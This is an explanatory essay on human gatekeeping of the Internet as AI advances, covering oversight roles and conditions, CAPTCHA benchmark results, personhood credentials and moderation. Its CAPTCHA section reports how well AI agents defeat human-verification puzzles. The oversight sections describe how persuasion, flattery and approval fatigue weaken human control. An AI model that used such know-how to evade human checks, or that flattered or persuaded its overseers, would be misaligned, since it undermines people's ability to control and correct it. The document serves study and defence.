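# Can humans remain the gatekeepers of the Internet as machine intelligence advances?

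## What do human gatekeepers do on the Internet, and what do they need to do it?

In an information system, a gate is a point where a person or program admits, refuses, removes or stops something. Anyone who logs in to a bank, posts a photograph or sends an email passes through at least one. A gatekeeper is whoever makes the decision, writes the rule for it, or can overrule the result. For most of the Internet's history, the gatekeepers have been people, helped by fairly simple programs. AI systems now produce a growing share of what arrives at the gates, and companies also use them to sort it. Some of these systems are AI agents, which use software tools to take actions over many steps instead of only answering questions.

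Four gates matter most here. The first is entry to a service, where a website admits visitors or turns them away, often after checking whether they are human. The second is publication, where a platform or community allows, hides or removes posts. The third is the acceptance of code, where a software project accepts or rejects proposed changes. Because many programs share the same components, one bad change can affect many of them. The fourth is network defence, where an organisation blocks traffic, shuts out intruders or disconnects machines.

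Komaitis argues in *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet* (2026) that no single actor controlled entry, identity or publication on the early Internet. People still acted as gatekeepers on Usenet, a system of discussion groups older than the web. The newsletter essay *Death of the Gatekeeper*, from Notes from the End of Time, describes how users wrote "killfiles" to hide messages they did not want to see. Communities there soon imposed their own rules.

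### Three roles at every gate

A gatekeeper has to know the rules, look at each case, and decide whether to set a rule aside. One office could once do all three. In 1972 the Associated Press received Nick Ut's photograph of Vietnamese children running from a napalm strike, one of them a naked girl. The AP's photo bureau first rejected the picture for its nudity. After a long and heated discussion, Hal Buell, the photo editor in New York, used his authority to make an exception and let it run.

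In 2016 Facebook removed a Norwegian journalist's post that included the same photograph, suspended him for a time, and apologised more than a week later. Facebook had followed its rule against pictures of naked children, a rule few people would dispute. Justin Osofsky, a vice president of the company, explained that it is hard to screen millions of posts case by case every week. At that scale, the three jobs are no longer done together.

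Human gatekeepers can judge individual cases, such as a post, a visitor or a change. They can write rules that settle in advance how a machine should treat every case of a given kind. They can also overrule a machine by reversing a particular result or stopping the machine altogether. A company that says people are in charge of a gate may mean any of these, and evidence that people do one does little to show that they do the others.

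| Gate | Judging the case | Writing the rule | Overruling or stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to a service | A clerk checks an applicant's documents | A site owner chooses the test that every visitor must pass | Support staff reopen a wrongly locked account |
| Publication | A moderator reads the post | A platform sets the policy that its software applies | A reviewer restores the post on appeal |
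| Acceptance of code | A maintainer reads the change | A project decides which checks allow an automatic merge | A maintainer takes an accepted change back out |
| Defence of a network | An analyst decides whether an alert is a real attack | A security team sets the conditions for an automatic block | An engineer lifts the block or disconnects the system |

People still do the first job in some places. *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (Gilbert, 2026) describes the volunteers who curate Reddit and Wikipedia. Gilbert, who moderates a Reddit community where experts answer questions about history, says that keeping such places human is grueling work.

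### The spam filter

Email is the clearest case of a gate where people gave up the first role long ago and kept the other two. Software screens each message before anyone reads it, and hardly anybody would want a stranger to read their mail instead. The software computes a score from the sending server, the links, the wording and how recipients treated similar messages. A message with a low score goes to the inbox, and one above a threshold goes to the junk folder, or the server refuses it outright.

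People still have to decide how strict a filter should be, even when it gets better at sorting. Suppose a filter handles a million messages a day. At one setting, it lets through 20,000 junk messages and hides 50 real ones. At a stricter setting, it lets through 5,000 junk messages but hides 500 real ones. Someone has to decide whether blocking 15,000 more junk messages is worth hiding 450 more real ones, and the answer may differ between a hospital and a hobby club. People can also overrule the filter. A recipient can rescue a message from the junk folder, and an administrator can switch off a setting that misfires. These corrections often go back into the filter as training examples. *A Survey of Human-in-the-loop for Machine Learning* (2021) lists spam filtering among the security tasks where systems built around human input have performed well.

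This arrangement has weaknesses, though, and they matter more at other gates. The operator of a modern spam filter picks training examples and a threshold, and the software derives the rule. The operator can test that rule but can't read it as a set of reasons. The recipient can overrule the filter on messages in the junk folder, but never learns about those the server refused. Spam filtering mistakes, such as a lost newsletter, usually do little harm, while a flawed component in a hospital's software could do a great deal. People's comfort with automatic spam filtering is therefore weak evidence that they should hand over judgement elsewhere.

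### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers usually describe these arrangements by a person's place relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information and acts on it. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the machine acts while a person watches and can intervene. With people out of the loop, nobody can approve the machine's actions or intervene as it acts.

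In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) replace the vague metaphor of the loop with a test of cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process can produce no effective output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default but the person could prevent, change or override it. Baum and Laux illustrate the difference with two adjacent steps on an older scale of automation. At the first, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At the second, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. The scale treats this as one more increment of machine authority, but it reverses the effect of the human's silence, which stops the action at the first step and allows it at the second.

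A mandatory signature puts a person in the loop, however routinely the person signs. The phrase "human in the loop" therefore describes a person's position in a chain of causes, whether or not anybody thought about the decision.

Baum and Laux also sort people on the loop by when they act. Some watch in real time and can step in at once. Others review logs daily or weekly, too late to change the decisions they review but early enough to change how the system handles later ones. A third group sets limits and permissions before the system runs, which the paper calls anticipatory oversight. This is close to the role of writing the rule, but Baum and Laux require that people be able to inspect what the system does and revise the limits. If nobody can revise a limit during the system's life, setting it is ordinary design, because whoever chose it no longer exercises control.

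One person may hold several positions at once. For example, a driver is in the loop for lane changes if an automated car needs confirmation to make them, and on the loop for routes if the car picks its own unless the driver objects. In an emergency, the car brakes faster than any driver could react, so the most a person can do is adjust the trigger distance beforehand. A network engineer can have the same mix of roles with software that blocks attacks.

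Other terms place people further from the action. The European Commission, presenting its expert group's guidelines for trustworthy AI, names a "human-in-command" approach alongside the other two. In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) describe a "post loop" stage, at which people prevent or redress errors and harms. They warn that careless delegation can weaken people's ability to monitor a system and to put things right.

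Most organisations seem to be cautious now and expect to loosen human control over time. Almost all participants interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that a human in the loop is the present default, and many expected humans to move to supervising from on the loop. One, discussing the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at the start and would "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, of which 68% ran for at most ten steps before an intervention and 74% relied primarily on human evaluation. According to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), oversight of AI agents will spread from high-risk settings to less critical tasks and to a wider range of people, many of whom will presumably have no training for it.

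### Four conditions of effective oversight

A position in or on the loop gives a person an opportunity. Whether the person can use it is a separate matter. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when its risks require it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what must be true of such a person for the intervention to work. They name four conditions, all of them necessary:

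- Causal power: the person can bring about a sufficient change in the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- Self-control: the person can decide on any of the available actions and carry it through.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other interests at stake.

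A maintainer is a person with authority to accept or refuse changes to a software project. Suppose one maintainer looks after a small library that reads image files, and thousands of other programs include it. A contributor offers a 300-line change that makes the library faster. One line removes a check on the size of the incoming file, which creates a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use. An attacker could now craft an image that overwrites memory and runs the attacker's own commands. If all four conditions hold, the maintainer reads the change, notices the missing check and refuses the change until the contributor restores it.

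A maintainer without causal power might spot the flaw and press "reject", but the flawed version still ships because the project's release script accepts every change after an hour. Sterz and colleagues call such a button a pseudo-option and distinguish it from an option that is real but unattractive. If rejecting the change would work but would delay a release and annoy users, the maintainer still has causal power. An option can also exist on paper but be unusable in practice, as when the chance to override lasts a fraction of a second.

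A maintainer may have the button but lack epistemic access, the understanding needed to judge a change. If the change runs to 20,000 lines in a language the maintainer reads poorly, and its summary includes the gain in speed but not the check, the maintainer will see no reason to reject it and will approve it, despite having the power to refuse and the will to do so if they knew about the flaw. They could be ignorant of much of the library and still know enough to catch this flaw. More information can even hurt. An automated reviewer's "no problems found" at the top of the page may anchor the maintainer, drawing attention to whatever agrees with it. Sterz and colleagues mention a possible remedy, which is to show the machine's verdict only after the person has reached one.

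Without self-control, a maintainer can approve a flawed change even when the code on the screen shows that a check is missing and they know exactly what such flaws look like. On the sixtieth request since midnight, they skim past the line and press "approve". Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. Approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as requests pile up, is a failure of self-control. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is partly one too, though it also damages epistemic access. Speed alone does not remove self-control, because on Sterz and colleagues' account a worker who slams a stop button by reflex has still made a decision.

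Finally, a maintainer may be powerful, informed and alert but lack fitting intentions. The maintainer might let the flaw through because a sponsor has promised money if the faster version is out by Friday. Or the maintainer might be an attacker who earned the post through months of helpful work. Better tools don't fix this and may make it worse, since a hostile gatekeeper with good information can do more damage than a confused one. Milder problems with intentions are common. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must both guard against unfair hiring and pick the best candidates, and who may find that the two duties conflict. They also suspect that requiring a report after every override could discourage people from overriding at all.

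They argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so effective oversight consists of moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this account, a maintainer who had no working button, or no way to understand the change, is not responsible for the flaw, even though the approval carries their name. Gaube and colleagues regard this as the most critical way for oversight to fail: people are given responsibility without the agency to prevent harm, and everyone else has an illusion of control.

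The paper that proposes the four conditions is conceptual, and it tests them against the wording of the EU's AI Act, not the records of real overseers. It leaves "sufficient" and "fitting" vague on purpose, because a factory robot and an admissions tool call for different powers and because effectiveness comes in degrees. The conditions are also somewhat circular. A person has enough epistemic access, by definition, if they know enough to achieve their objectives, so a maintainer who misses the flaw did not have enough. They therefore help locate a failure, but they are a poor guide to how often failures will happen. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and that measurement is also needed to tell whether a gatekeeper is effective.

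### The question stated exactly

Public debate raises several related questions. Sine (2026), in *Don't Let AI Become the Internet's Gatekeeper*, worries that a few AI platforms will determine which businesses customers see. He is an executive at GoDaddy, whose customers are businesses that want people to find them online. Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, ask who acts through the Internet once software agents act for people. CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* covers the fear that rogue agents could take down the whole network.

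The narrower question here is whether some person in one role at one gate can still make decisions that govern what happens there once machines match or exceed people at the tasks involved. That person would need enough power to affect the outcome, ability to know the relevant facts, and self-control, along with suitable intentions.

"Match or exceed" may mean four things, one of which is speed. If a machine is faster than its human gatekeepers, they lose causal power first, because the harm is complete before anyone can intervene. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) already called a human in the loop impractical where decisions come too quickly and nobody can slow them down.

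Or it may produce more than people can read, which weakens their self-control and their epistemic access. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents generate intermediate actions and outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them. In a small workshop study, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave participants 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 exam answers, or under 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the system's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline answers, and so had in effect begun to move from judging every case to supervising a process.

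Machines with similar accuracy can also need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without human review differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review at a rate of 39.2% and the other at 29.6%. If those rates are shares of tasks, the first system would need 960 more reviews over 10,000 tasks.

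Greater machine skill threatens epistemic access more directly. A maintainer who has the time and power to reject a change still can't evaluate it if it rests on mathematics they can't follow. Sterz and colleagues repeat an irony noted by earlier critics, that organisations bring in a system to improve on human experts and then appoint those same experts to catch its mistakes.

Persuasion differs from the other threats because it acts on the gatekeeper. A system that argues well can change what a person believes about a case, which is a loss of epistemic access, or what the person wants to do about it, which affects fitting intentions. This extends the scheme of Sterz and colleagues, who do not treat persuasion as a separate threat. Persuasion can be dangerous even without deceit. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which flattering models endorsed users' behaviour more often than human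 judges did, and users trusted those models more.

None of this requires a machine that is better than people at everything. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) illustrate this with a schematic "capability-control gap", G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI(t) is what AI systems can do at time t and C_control(t) is people's combined capacity to understand, constrain and interrupt them. Neither term has an agreed unit, so they treat the gap as shorthand and warn that even a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate. A limited system can still be hard to control if its owners deploy it widely or connect it to important decisions, but people can also delegate a great deal and keep the right to revise the arrangement.

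Whether humans can remain gatekeepers therefore depends on which of the three roles they have. Judging every case is the hardest role to keep, because a person must meet all four conditions for each case, as fast as cases arrive. Rules can be written in advance at a human pace, and Baum and Laux think this kind of control may stay viable where speed, opacity and scale defeat the others. It requires foresight and regular checks on what the rule has been doing. Overruling requires attention to far fewer cases, but someone has to find out which cases they are, and the override must still work. In spam filtering, humans no longer judge every message, but they still control the rule, and recipients can overrule the filter only when they can still see the message.

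## Can a website still tell a person from a machine?

For more than twenty years, websites have used software to check whether each visitor is a person. A busy login page may receive thousands of attempts an hour, too many for staff to examine, so the site's owner chooses an automated test that people should find easy and programs should find hard. Such a test is usually called a CAPTCHA, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Owners use these tests at registration, login and checkout because a program that gets through once can get through thousands of times, to open fake accounts, try stolen passwords or buy up concert tickets. Owners also decide when the test appears and how many mistakes to allow.

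### From distorted letters to behavioural scores

*COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a CAPTCHA usually works. The visitor's browser shows one or more images and an instruction, such as to click every square with a traffic light. The correct answer stays on the server. Once the visitor submits an answer, the browser gets a token and sends it to the website, which checks it with the CAPTCHA provider and gets back a pass or a fail. A pass shows that the answer was correct, but not who or what gave it.

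The first CAPTCHAs showed distorted letters, which software of the time read badly. Researchers published an attack on one in 2003, the same year the inventors published their best-known paper on the idea. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) trace the later history in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*. Neural networks learned to read the letters better than people do, so providers switched to photographs and asked visitors to pick out the buses or bridges. Image recognition software became able to solve those too, and providers moved on to small games in which the visitor rotates an object or matches icons.

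Some providers stopped relying on puzzles. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, released in 2018, scores each visitor between 0 and 1 based on how they use the site. The site's owner picks a threshold and decides what happens below it. Behavioural systems can use pointer movements, timing, the browser's settings and its history with the provider. These signals are evidence of how closely a visitor resembles earlier human visitors, so a person who navigates by keyboard and blocks tracking may look like a program, and an AI agent working inside someone's own logged-in browser may look like its owner. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier research in which programs learned to imitate human interaction well enough to get past behavioural tests.

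### What machines can solve

In the spring of 2025, AI agents still did badly at modern CAPTCHA puzzles. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested agents built on nine language models on 20 types of puzzle in a real browser. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles, while the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3, solved 40.0%. No other agent solved more than 25%.

Wang and colleagues cleaned up that collection and kept 378 puzzles of 18 types. They tested seven model configurations from four developers. Each model received the images and the instruction and replied with a choice, a number or a position, so it never had to operate a browser. With the instructions a visitor would see, GPT-5, the strongest, got 59.4% right on the first try, and the average across all seven was 42.3%. With clearer instructions, GPT-5 got 60.7%.

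Eleven of the 18 puzzle types had average success rates above 40%, the level at which Wang and colleagues call a puzzle broken. Most of these require the solver to recognise something or choose among a few options, such as finding the squares that contain a fox. Another type, which requires clicking on a particular shape, stayed near 30%, but they treated it as effectively broken because its success rate was trending upward. The remaining six averaged below 20% and mostly required an exact position, a count or a sequence. GPT-5 often described the right procedure for these but failed to carry it out. On one puzzle, it explained how to follow a car's path to its end but picked a point more than 700 pixels away.

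Wang and colleagues proposed that websites exploit these weaknesses. To test this, they changed an animal puzzle so that solvers had to click each visible eye. GPT-5's success rate fell from over 95% to zero, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved it 23.3% of the time. The researchers expect people to find the new version easy, but *COGNITION* includes no human experiments. Its human comparison figures come from older measurements of paid solvers, who got roughly 80–90% right on the first try.

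Some of the weaknesses did not last long. For *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) made new puzzles of the same general types, with 200 of each for testing. They gave the test puzzles to two people and a range of models, including the newer GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The table covers the six types that were hardest for the models in *COGNITION*.

| Puzzle type | GPT-5, tested by Wang and colleagues | Best of three commercial models, tested by Zhang and colleagues | People, tested by Zhang and colleagues |
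|---|---|---|---|
| Click icons in a given order | 10% | 81.5% (GPT-5.4) | 97.5% |
| Mark the end of a path | 15% | 88.5% (GPT-5.4) | 100% |
| Rotate an object to match another | 0% | 70.0% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 100% |
| Click the largest area | 20% | 37.5% (GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 97.5% |
| Select every patch with an object | 30% | 12.5% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 73.5% |
| Add up the dice | 0% | 22.5% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 83.0% |

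The two sets of results are only roughly comparable, because the images and the way of answering both changed. Some of GPT-5's scores also rest on ten or eleven puzzles, so one more correct answer would add about ten points, but that can't explain a rise from 10% to 81.5%. However, selecting patches and adding up dice remain hard for every model in the comparison. A website that used only those two puzzle types would keep most of these agents out, but it would also turn away about a fifth of people on their first try.

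People solved 94.1% of the puzzles across all 20 types, compared with 69.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 55.6% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 49.4% for GPT-5.4. A much smaller model that Zhang and colleagues trained on such puzzles reached 71.7%, so a capable solver doesn't have to be a large commercial system. People had little or no advantage on some of the most familiar tests. When the task was to select every picture of a given object from a grid of nine, people succeeded 65.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 64.0%.

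*HLL* (Song, Su et al., 2026), short for "Humanity's Last Line of Verification", tested eight models on ten types of puzzle. The models had to operate a simulated verification page, clicking and dragging until they submitted an answer or ran out of time. On clean pages, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8%, GPT-5.4 70.0%, and the weakest model, Qwen-Max, 9.4%. The highest scores matter most to a website, since an attacker can choose which model to use.

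Song and colleagues then surrounded the puzzles with clutter and decoy buttons, which lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score to 79.2% but left GPT-5.4's almost unchanged. On slider puzzles, GPT-5.4 even rose from 68.5% to 100%, which suggests that individual scores are noisy, since distractions shouldn't make a puzzle easier. Harder versions of five puzzle types had a larger effect, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 62.0% on those.

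Scores dropped most when Song and colleagues checked the record of clicks and movements as well as the answer, which they did for eight of the ten types. A slider had to travel across the screen, for example, and each move on a board had to be legal. On these eight types, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88.0% to 23.8%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 71.3% to 45.0%, which was then the highest score.

| Puzzle type in *HLL* | Average of eight models, clean page | Best model, clean page | Best model, movements also checked |
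|---|---|---|---|
| Copy distorted text | 84.8% | 100% | not tested |
| Align a slider | 54.0% | 98.25% | 48.25% |
| Place a jigsaw piece | 55.5% | 97.75% | 29.75% |
| Solve a logic or arithmetic task | 53.3% | 96.25% | not tested |
| Select images of a category | 47.3% | 98.0% | 51.5% |
| Choose the missing patch | 44.5% | 98.25% | 50.25% |
| Click objects in a photograph in order | 43.0% | 96.5% | 50.5% |
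| Rearrange pieces on a board | 38.0% | 88.0% | 90.25% |
| Restore swapped tiles | 25.3% | 96.5% | 50.25% |
| Click icons in order | 21.0% | 55.5% | 20.25% |

These results favour behavioural checks over harder pictures, at least for now. But *HLL* reports no human baseline, so it doesn't show how many people the movement check would reject. Song and colleagues also note that their simulation doesn't reproduce commercial providers' full detection systems.

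Liu and colleagues report the most encouraging result for defenders. They designed 27 new types of puzzle around things that agents do poorly, such as combining evidence from a moving image or dragging a piece to the right place. People solved 98.8% of the puzzles, in 31 seconds on average. The best agent, built on GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, solved 5.9%, and the run cost more than $3,100 in fees. They also report that leading models solved 80–100% of puzzles of two older types, so the new designs restored a gap between people and machines.

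But part of that gap comes from how Liu and colleagues chose the puzzles. They kept a type only if Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30% of a pilot set and people solved more than 90% of a sample, so similar models were likely to score low. The types that machines became able to solve between *COGNITION* and *CaptchaArena* also give some reason to doubt that the gap will last. None of these five studies tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, which their developers announced in September 2026, so the published rates are best read as a minimum for what machines can do today.

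### Three tries instead of one

Websites usually allow several attempts, because people make mistakes. If a solver passes each test with probability p, independently of its other tries, it fails three in a row with probability (1 − p)^3 and passes at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^3. A solver that succeeds 60% of the time, roughly GPT-5's rate in *COGNITION*, therefore has a 1 − 0.4^3, or about 94%, chance of getting through in three tries. Even a solver with a 5.9% success rate gets through about 17% of the time.

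The formula makes the strong assumption that tries are independent. Suppose a solver always solves six of ten puzzle types and never solves the other four. If each puzzle's type is chosen at random, the formula holds and the solver passes within three tries 94% of the time. If the site follows a failure with another puzzle of the same type, extra tries don't help and the rate stays at 60%.

Measurements show the same problem. An earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' trained model solved 70.5% of the puzzles on one try and 86.0% when allowed five tries at the same puzzle, but the formula predicts 99.8% for five tries. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5 up to three attempts at nine difficult puzzle types, with a memory of its earlier failures. It succeeded in 24.4% of runs on average, close to the predicted 21.0%, but the predictions for individual types were far off in both directions. GPT-5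 scored 40% on the rotation puzzle, against a prediction of zero, and 40% on patch selection, against 65.7%. These figures are a rough check at best, because each type had only five runs and a single run changed its success rate by 20 percentage points.

A site owner could allow only one try. If 1,000 people and 1,000 agents had the success rates that Zhang and colleagues measured for people and for Gemini 3.5 Flash, one try would admit 941 people and 692 agents. Three independent tries would admit practically all the people and about 971 agents. Allowing one try instead of three would therefore stop about 279 more agents but shut out 59 people, and machines would still make up more than 40% of those admitted. No retry limit will make this a good test, though a limit can slow an attacker who needs many accounts.

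Programs could get past CAPTCHAs long before they could solve them, because "CAPTCHA farms" pay people to solve the puzzles for them. Wang and colleagues put the market price at roughly half a cent to two cents per puzzle. They estimate that GPT-5 solved the broken types for less than ten cents per success, so at 2025 prices it wasn't obviously cheaper than hired labour. Passing a CAPTCHA has therefore never shown that a visitor was a person, only that the visitor had obtained a correct answer. The puzzle mainly made each visit a little more expensive.

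### How much of the traffic is automated

Machines now account for more than half of web activity by some counts. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for many websites, put bots at 57.5% of requests for web pages in June 2026. Thales, a defence and security company, put them at 53% of traffic in 2025. The difference is not evidence of growth, because the firms count different things on different networks.

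Both companies sell defences against bots, so a high number helps their business. They also identify bots using the same kinds of signals that websites use. They will count a program that imitates a person well as human, and they may count a person with an unusual browser as a bot. The true share could be higher or lower than either estimate.

Requests are also a poor measure of who is using the web. Someone might open ten pages in half an hour while a search engine's crawler fetches a thousand. The crawler would account for 99% of the requests, even though only the person was reading the pages. Many bots are welcome, including crawlers that help people find a site and programs that check whether it is running. The figures show that a site can't treat automated visits as rare, but they don't show that most accounts, customers or readers are fake.

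### Credentials that prove there is a person

A website could accept proof that someone has already checked its visitors instead of testing them repeatedly. A personhood credential is digital proof that its holder is a real person, without revealing who they are. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues set out the idea in *Personhood credentials* (2024). They require that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to use it to trace the holder's activity or connect it across services.

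Suppose Amina wants to join a forum that requires one. She first goes to an issuer, which might be a government office, a bank or a private company. The issuer must confirm that she is a real person and hasn't enrolled before. Her phone then creates a long random number, k, which never leaves the phone. The phone sends the issuer a scrambled version, H(k), where H is a function that nobody can practically run backwards. The issuer adds H(k) to a list of enrolled people.

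When Amina opens her account, her phone sends the forum a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The forum can verify that her phone holds a secret number whose scrambled version appears on the issuer's list, without learning which entry is hers.

The forum also needs to know whether Amina already has an account. Her phone computes a second value, N = H(k, forum), from her secret and the forum's name, and proves that it used the same k. The forum gets the same N every time she comes back, so it can limit her to one account or enforce a ban. A shop gets a different value, H(k, shop), and the two sites can't match the values. The issuer can't match them either, because it never had k. The sites can still link her accounts if she gives both the same email address or if they compare her network address.

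World ID is the best-known attempt to build such a system. Tools for Humanity, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, developed it. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises. Software then turns the images into a code and compares it with the codes of everyone already enrolled. Kenya's government suspended enrolment in August 2023, and Spain's data protection authority ordered a halt in March 2024, both over concerns about personal data.

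Enforcing one credential per person gets harder as a system like this grows, because the issuer must compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. If the chance of a false match in one comparison is f and n people are enrolled, an honest newcomer is wrongly rejected with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. If f were one in ten billion, for illustration, about 1% of honest newcomers would be rejected with 100 million people enrolled, and nearly 10% with a billion. The issuer can reduce these errors by requiring a closer match before rejecting anyone, but then more people will manage to enrol twice.

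### Rented, stolen and coerced credentials

An operator can still pay people to use their credentials, as operators already pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, but a credential changes the price. At the rates Wang and colleagues cite, 10,000 passes from a CAPTCHA farm cost between $50 and $200. Opening 10,000 accounts at a service that allows one per credential takes 10,000 different people. If each wanted $10, the total would be $100,000. The $10 is only a guess, and in places where it is a day's wage, the supply of willing people could be large. Still, the number of people limits the number of accounts, whereas one person can solve many CAPTCHAs.

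The privacy protections also help the renter. One rented credential can open an account at the forum, the shop and every other service that accepts it. If the forum catches the renter, it can't warn the shop, because the two sites identify the account by unrelated values. Any design that let services share bans would close this gap, but it would also let them combine their data on honest users.

Theft raises a similar problem, because malicious software that copies the secret from Amina's phone can produce the same proofs as she can, and the issuer cannot see where the thief uses them. Issuers can make credentials expire after some months, and can cancel a stolen one when its owner reports the theft and enrols again. Both measures require people to return to the issuer, which is a long journey for some people outside cities. Special hardware that keeps the secret from leaving the phone makes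 copying harder, but it does little against a thief who has the phone itself.

Better cryptography can't solve coercion. An employer, a trafficker or an abusive partner can make someone enrol and hand over the phone, and the proof looks the same whether or not the holder was willing. Requiring a face scan at each use only means that the person has to be present. The best available defence is probably to let people cancel a credential later, from somewhere safe, without the phone.

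### Who gets left out, and who decides

Some people will have no credential because they lack documents, a suitable phone or an eye that the scanner can read, or because they have good reasons not to give an issuer their details. If 2% of a service's ten million users had no credential, a strict requirement would exclude 200,000 people. CAPTCHAs also exclude people, and Liu and colleagues warn about the burden on disabled users, as do Wang and colleagues. But someone who fails a puzzle can try another or find a site that uses a different test, while someone without a credential is excluded from every site that requires one.

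A credential system therefore moves much power from individual websites to issuers. An issuer that refuses Amina a credential, or cancels hers, can keep her out of every service that relies on that issuer, even if it knows nothing about her online activity. An issuer could also add entries for people who don't exist. If a government secretly created 100,000 of them, the forum would receive 100,000 valid proofs, and the privacy features would make the fraud difficult to find.

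Having several issuers would weaken each one's power to refuse people. It would also loosen the limit on accounts, since someone who enrols with five issuers may be able to open five accounts at a site that accepts them all. The site's protection would then depend on its least careful issuer. These are reasons to have outsiders audit issuers, to let people appeal refusals to human staff who can overrule the software, and to demand credentials only where duplicate accounts do real damage, not for reading a newspaper.

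### Agents that identify themselves

Many automated visitors have no reason to pretend to be people. Programs have traditionally given a name when they request a web page, but any program can give any name. Cryptographic signatures let a website verify who runs the program. The company that runs an agent creates a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the published one. In 2024 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the Internet's technical standards, published a general method for signing web requests.

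Valid signatures let a site owner write rules for particular operators. The owner might admit a search company's crawler, limit a shopping agent to ten requests a minute and block a firm that ignored earlier limits. But a signature isn't evidence that an agent will behave well. Programs can also leave their requests unsigned and keep posing as people, so a site that welcomes signed agents still has to decide how to handle unsigned requests.

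A site may also want to know whom an agent is acting for. Amina could authorise one to buy her a train ticket for up to €200 before Friday. Her phone would sign a statement containing the agent's public key, the permitted action, the spending limit and the expiry date. The railway's website would check her signature on the statement and the agent's signature on the request. It would also check that the purchase is within the limits and that she hasn't withdrawn the permission. If the agent passes part of the job to another agent, it can only give that agent the same permission or a narrower one.

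Amina could combine this with a personhood credential, so that the railway knows a real person gave the permission without learning her name. Adler and colleagues list this kind of verified delegation among the uses of their proposal. A person still writes the rule, because Amina sets the limits before the agent starts. The railway's software will refuse a ticket for €250, but it will accept a €180 ticket to the wrong city, even if a misleading web page tricked the agent into buying it. Who pays for that mistake is a legal question.

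### A person behind the account need not be deciding

Suppose the forum has adopted personhood credentials and Amina has a genuine one. She opens an account, connects an AI agent to it and goes to bed. Overnight the agent reads several hundred discussions and posts forty replies in her name. Every check succeeds because she is a real person with only one account and her own credential, even though no person decided what the replies would say.

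The forum could ask for a fresh face scan before each post. Amina would then have to be awake and holding the phone, but she could approve forty replies in two minutes without reading them. She would be in the loop by Baum and Laux's causal test, because nothing would appear without her contribution. The scan would not show whether she understood the replies or wanted to say what was in them. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, it would show her power to stop a post, but not her knowledge, self-control or intentions.

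A credential also does not show that its holder is honest. An attacker who spends months winning a maintainer's trust under a false name could hold a valid one, since the system deliberately hides names. A credential can make people easier to count and bans harder to escape. With a delegation attached, it can also connect an agent's actions to someone who authorized them.

How much a credential helps depends on what the site is trying to protect. A theatre that limits each person to four tickets needs to count people, and a credential does that well whether the person or a software agent makes the purchase. For an online petition, a credential can show that 50,000 signatures came from 50,000 people, but not that they had all read the text. A forum whose members come to talk with other people has the least to gain, because they care about who is writing. No check on entry can establish that,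 so moderators have to judge from the posts.

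## Who decides what may be published and seen?

Moderators of a small forum can read every post, but on a large platform, software screens each post first and moderators never see most of them.

### One post on its way through a platform

Suppose Lena posts a joke about her own community and uses a slur that its members have reclaimed, meaning they now use it about themselves without contempt. Within moments, software estimates how likely the joke is to break each of the platform's rules. People wrote those rules and chose the scores at which the software acts. If the threshold for removal is 0.9 and the joke scores 0.95 for hate speech, the software removes it before anyone reads it. If the joke scores 0.6, the software might show it to fewer people or hold it for a reviewer.

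If Lena's joke stays up, ranking software determines who sees it by predicting who will click, reply or hide it. Engineers choose what the software predicts and how much each prediction counts, but nobody decides where the joke appears in a particular reader's feed. A post can stay published but have almost no readers, and its author may never learn why.

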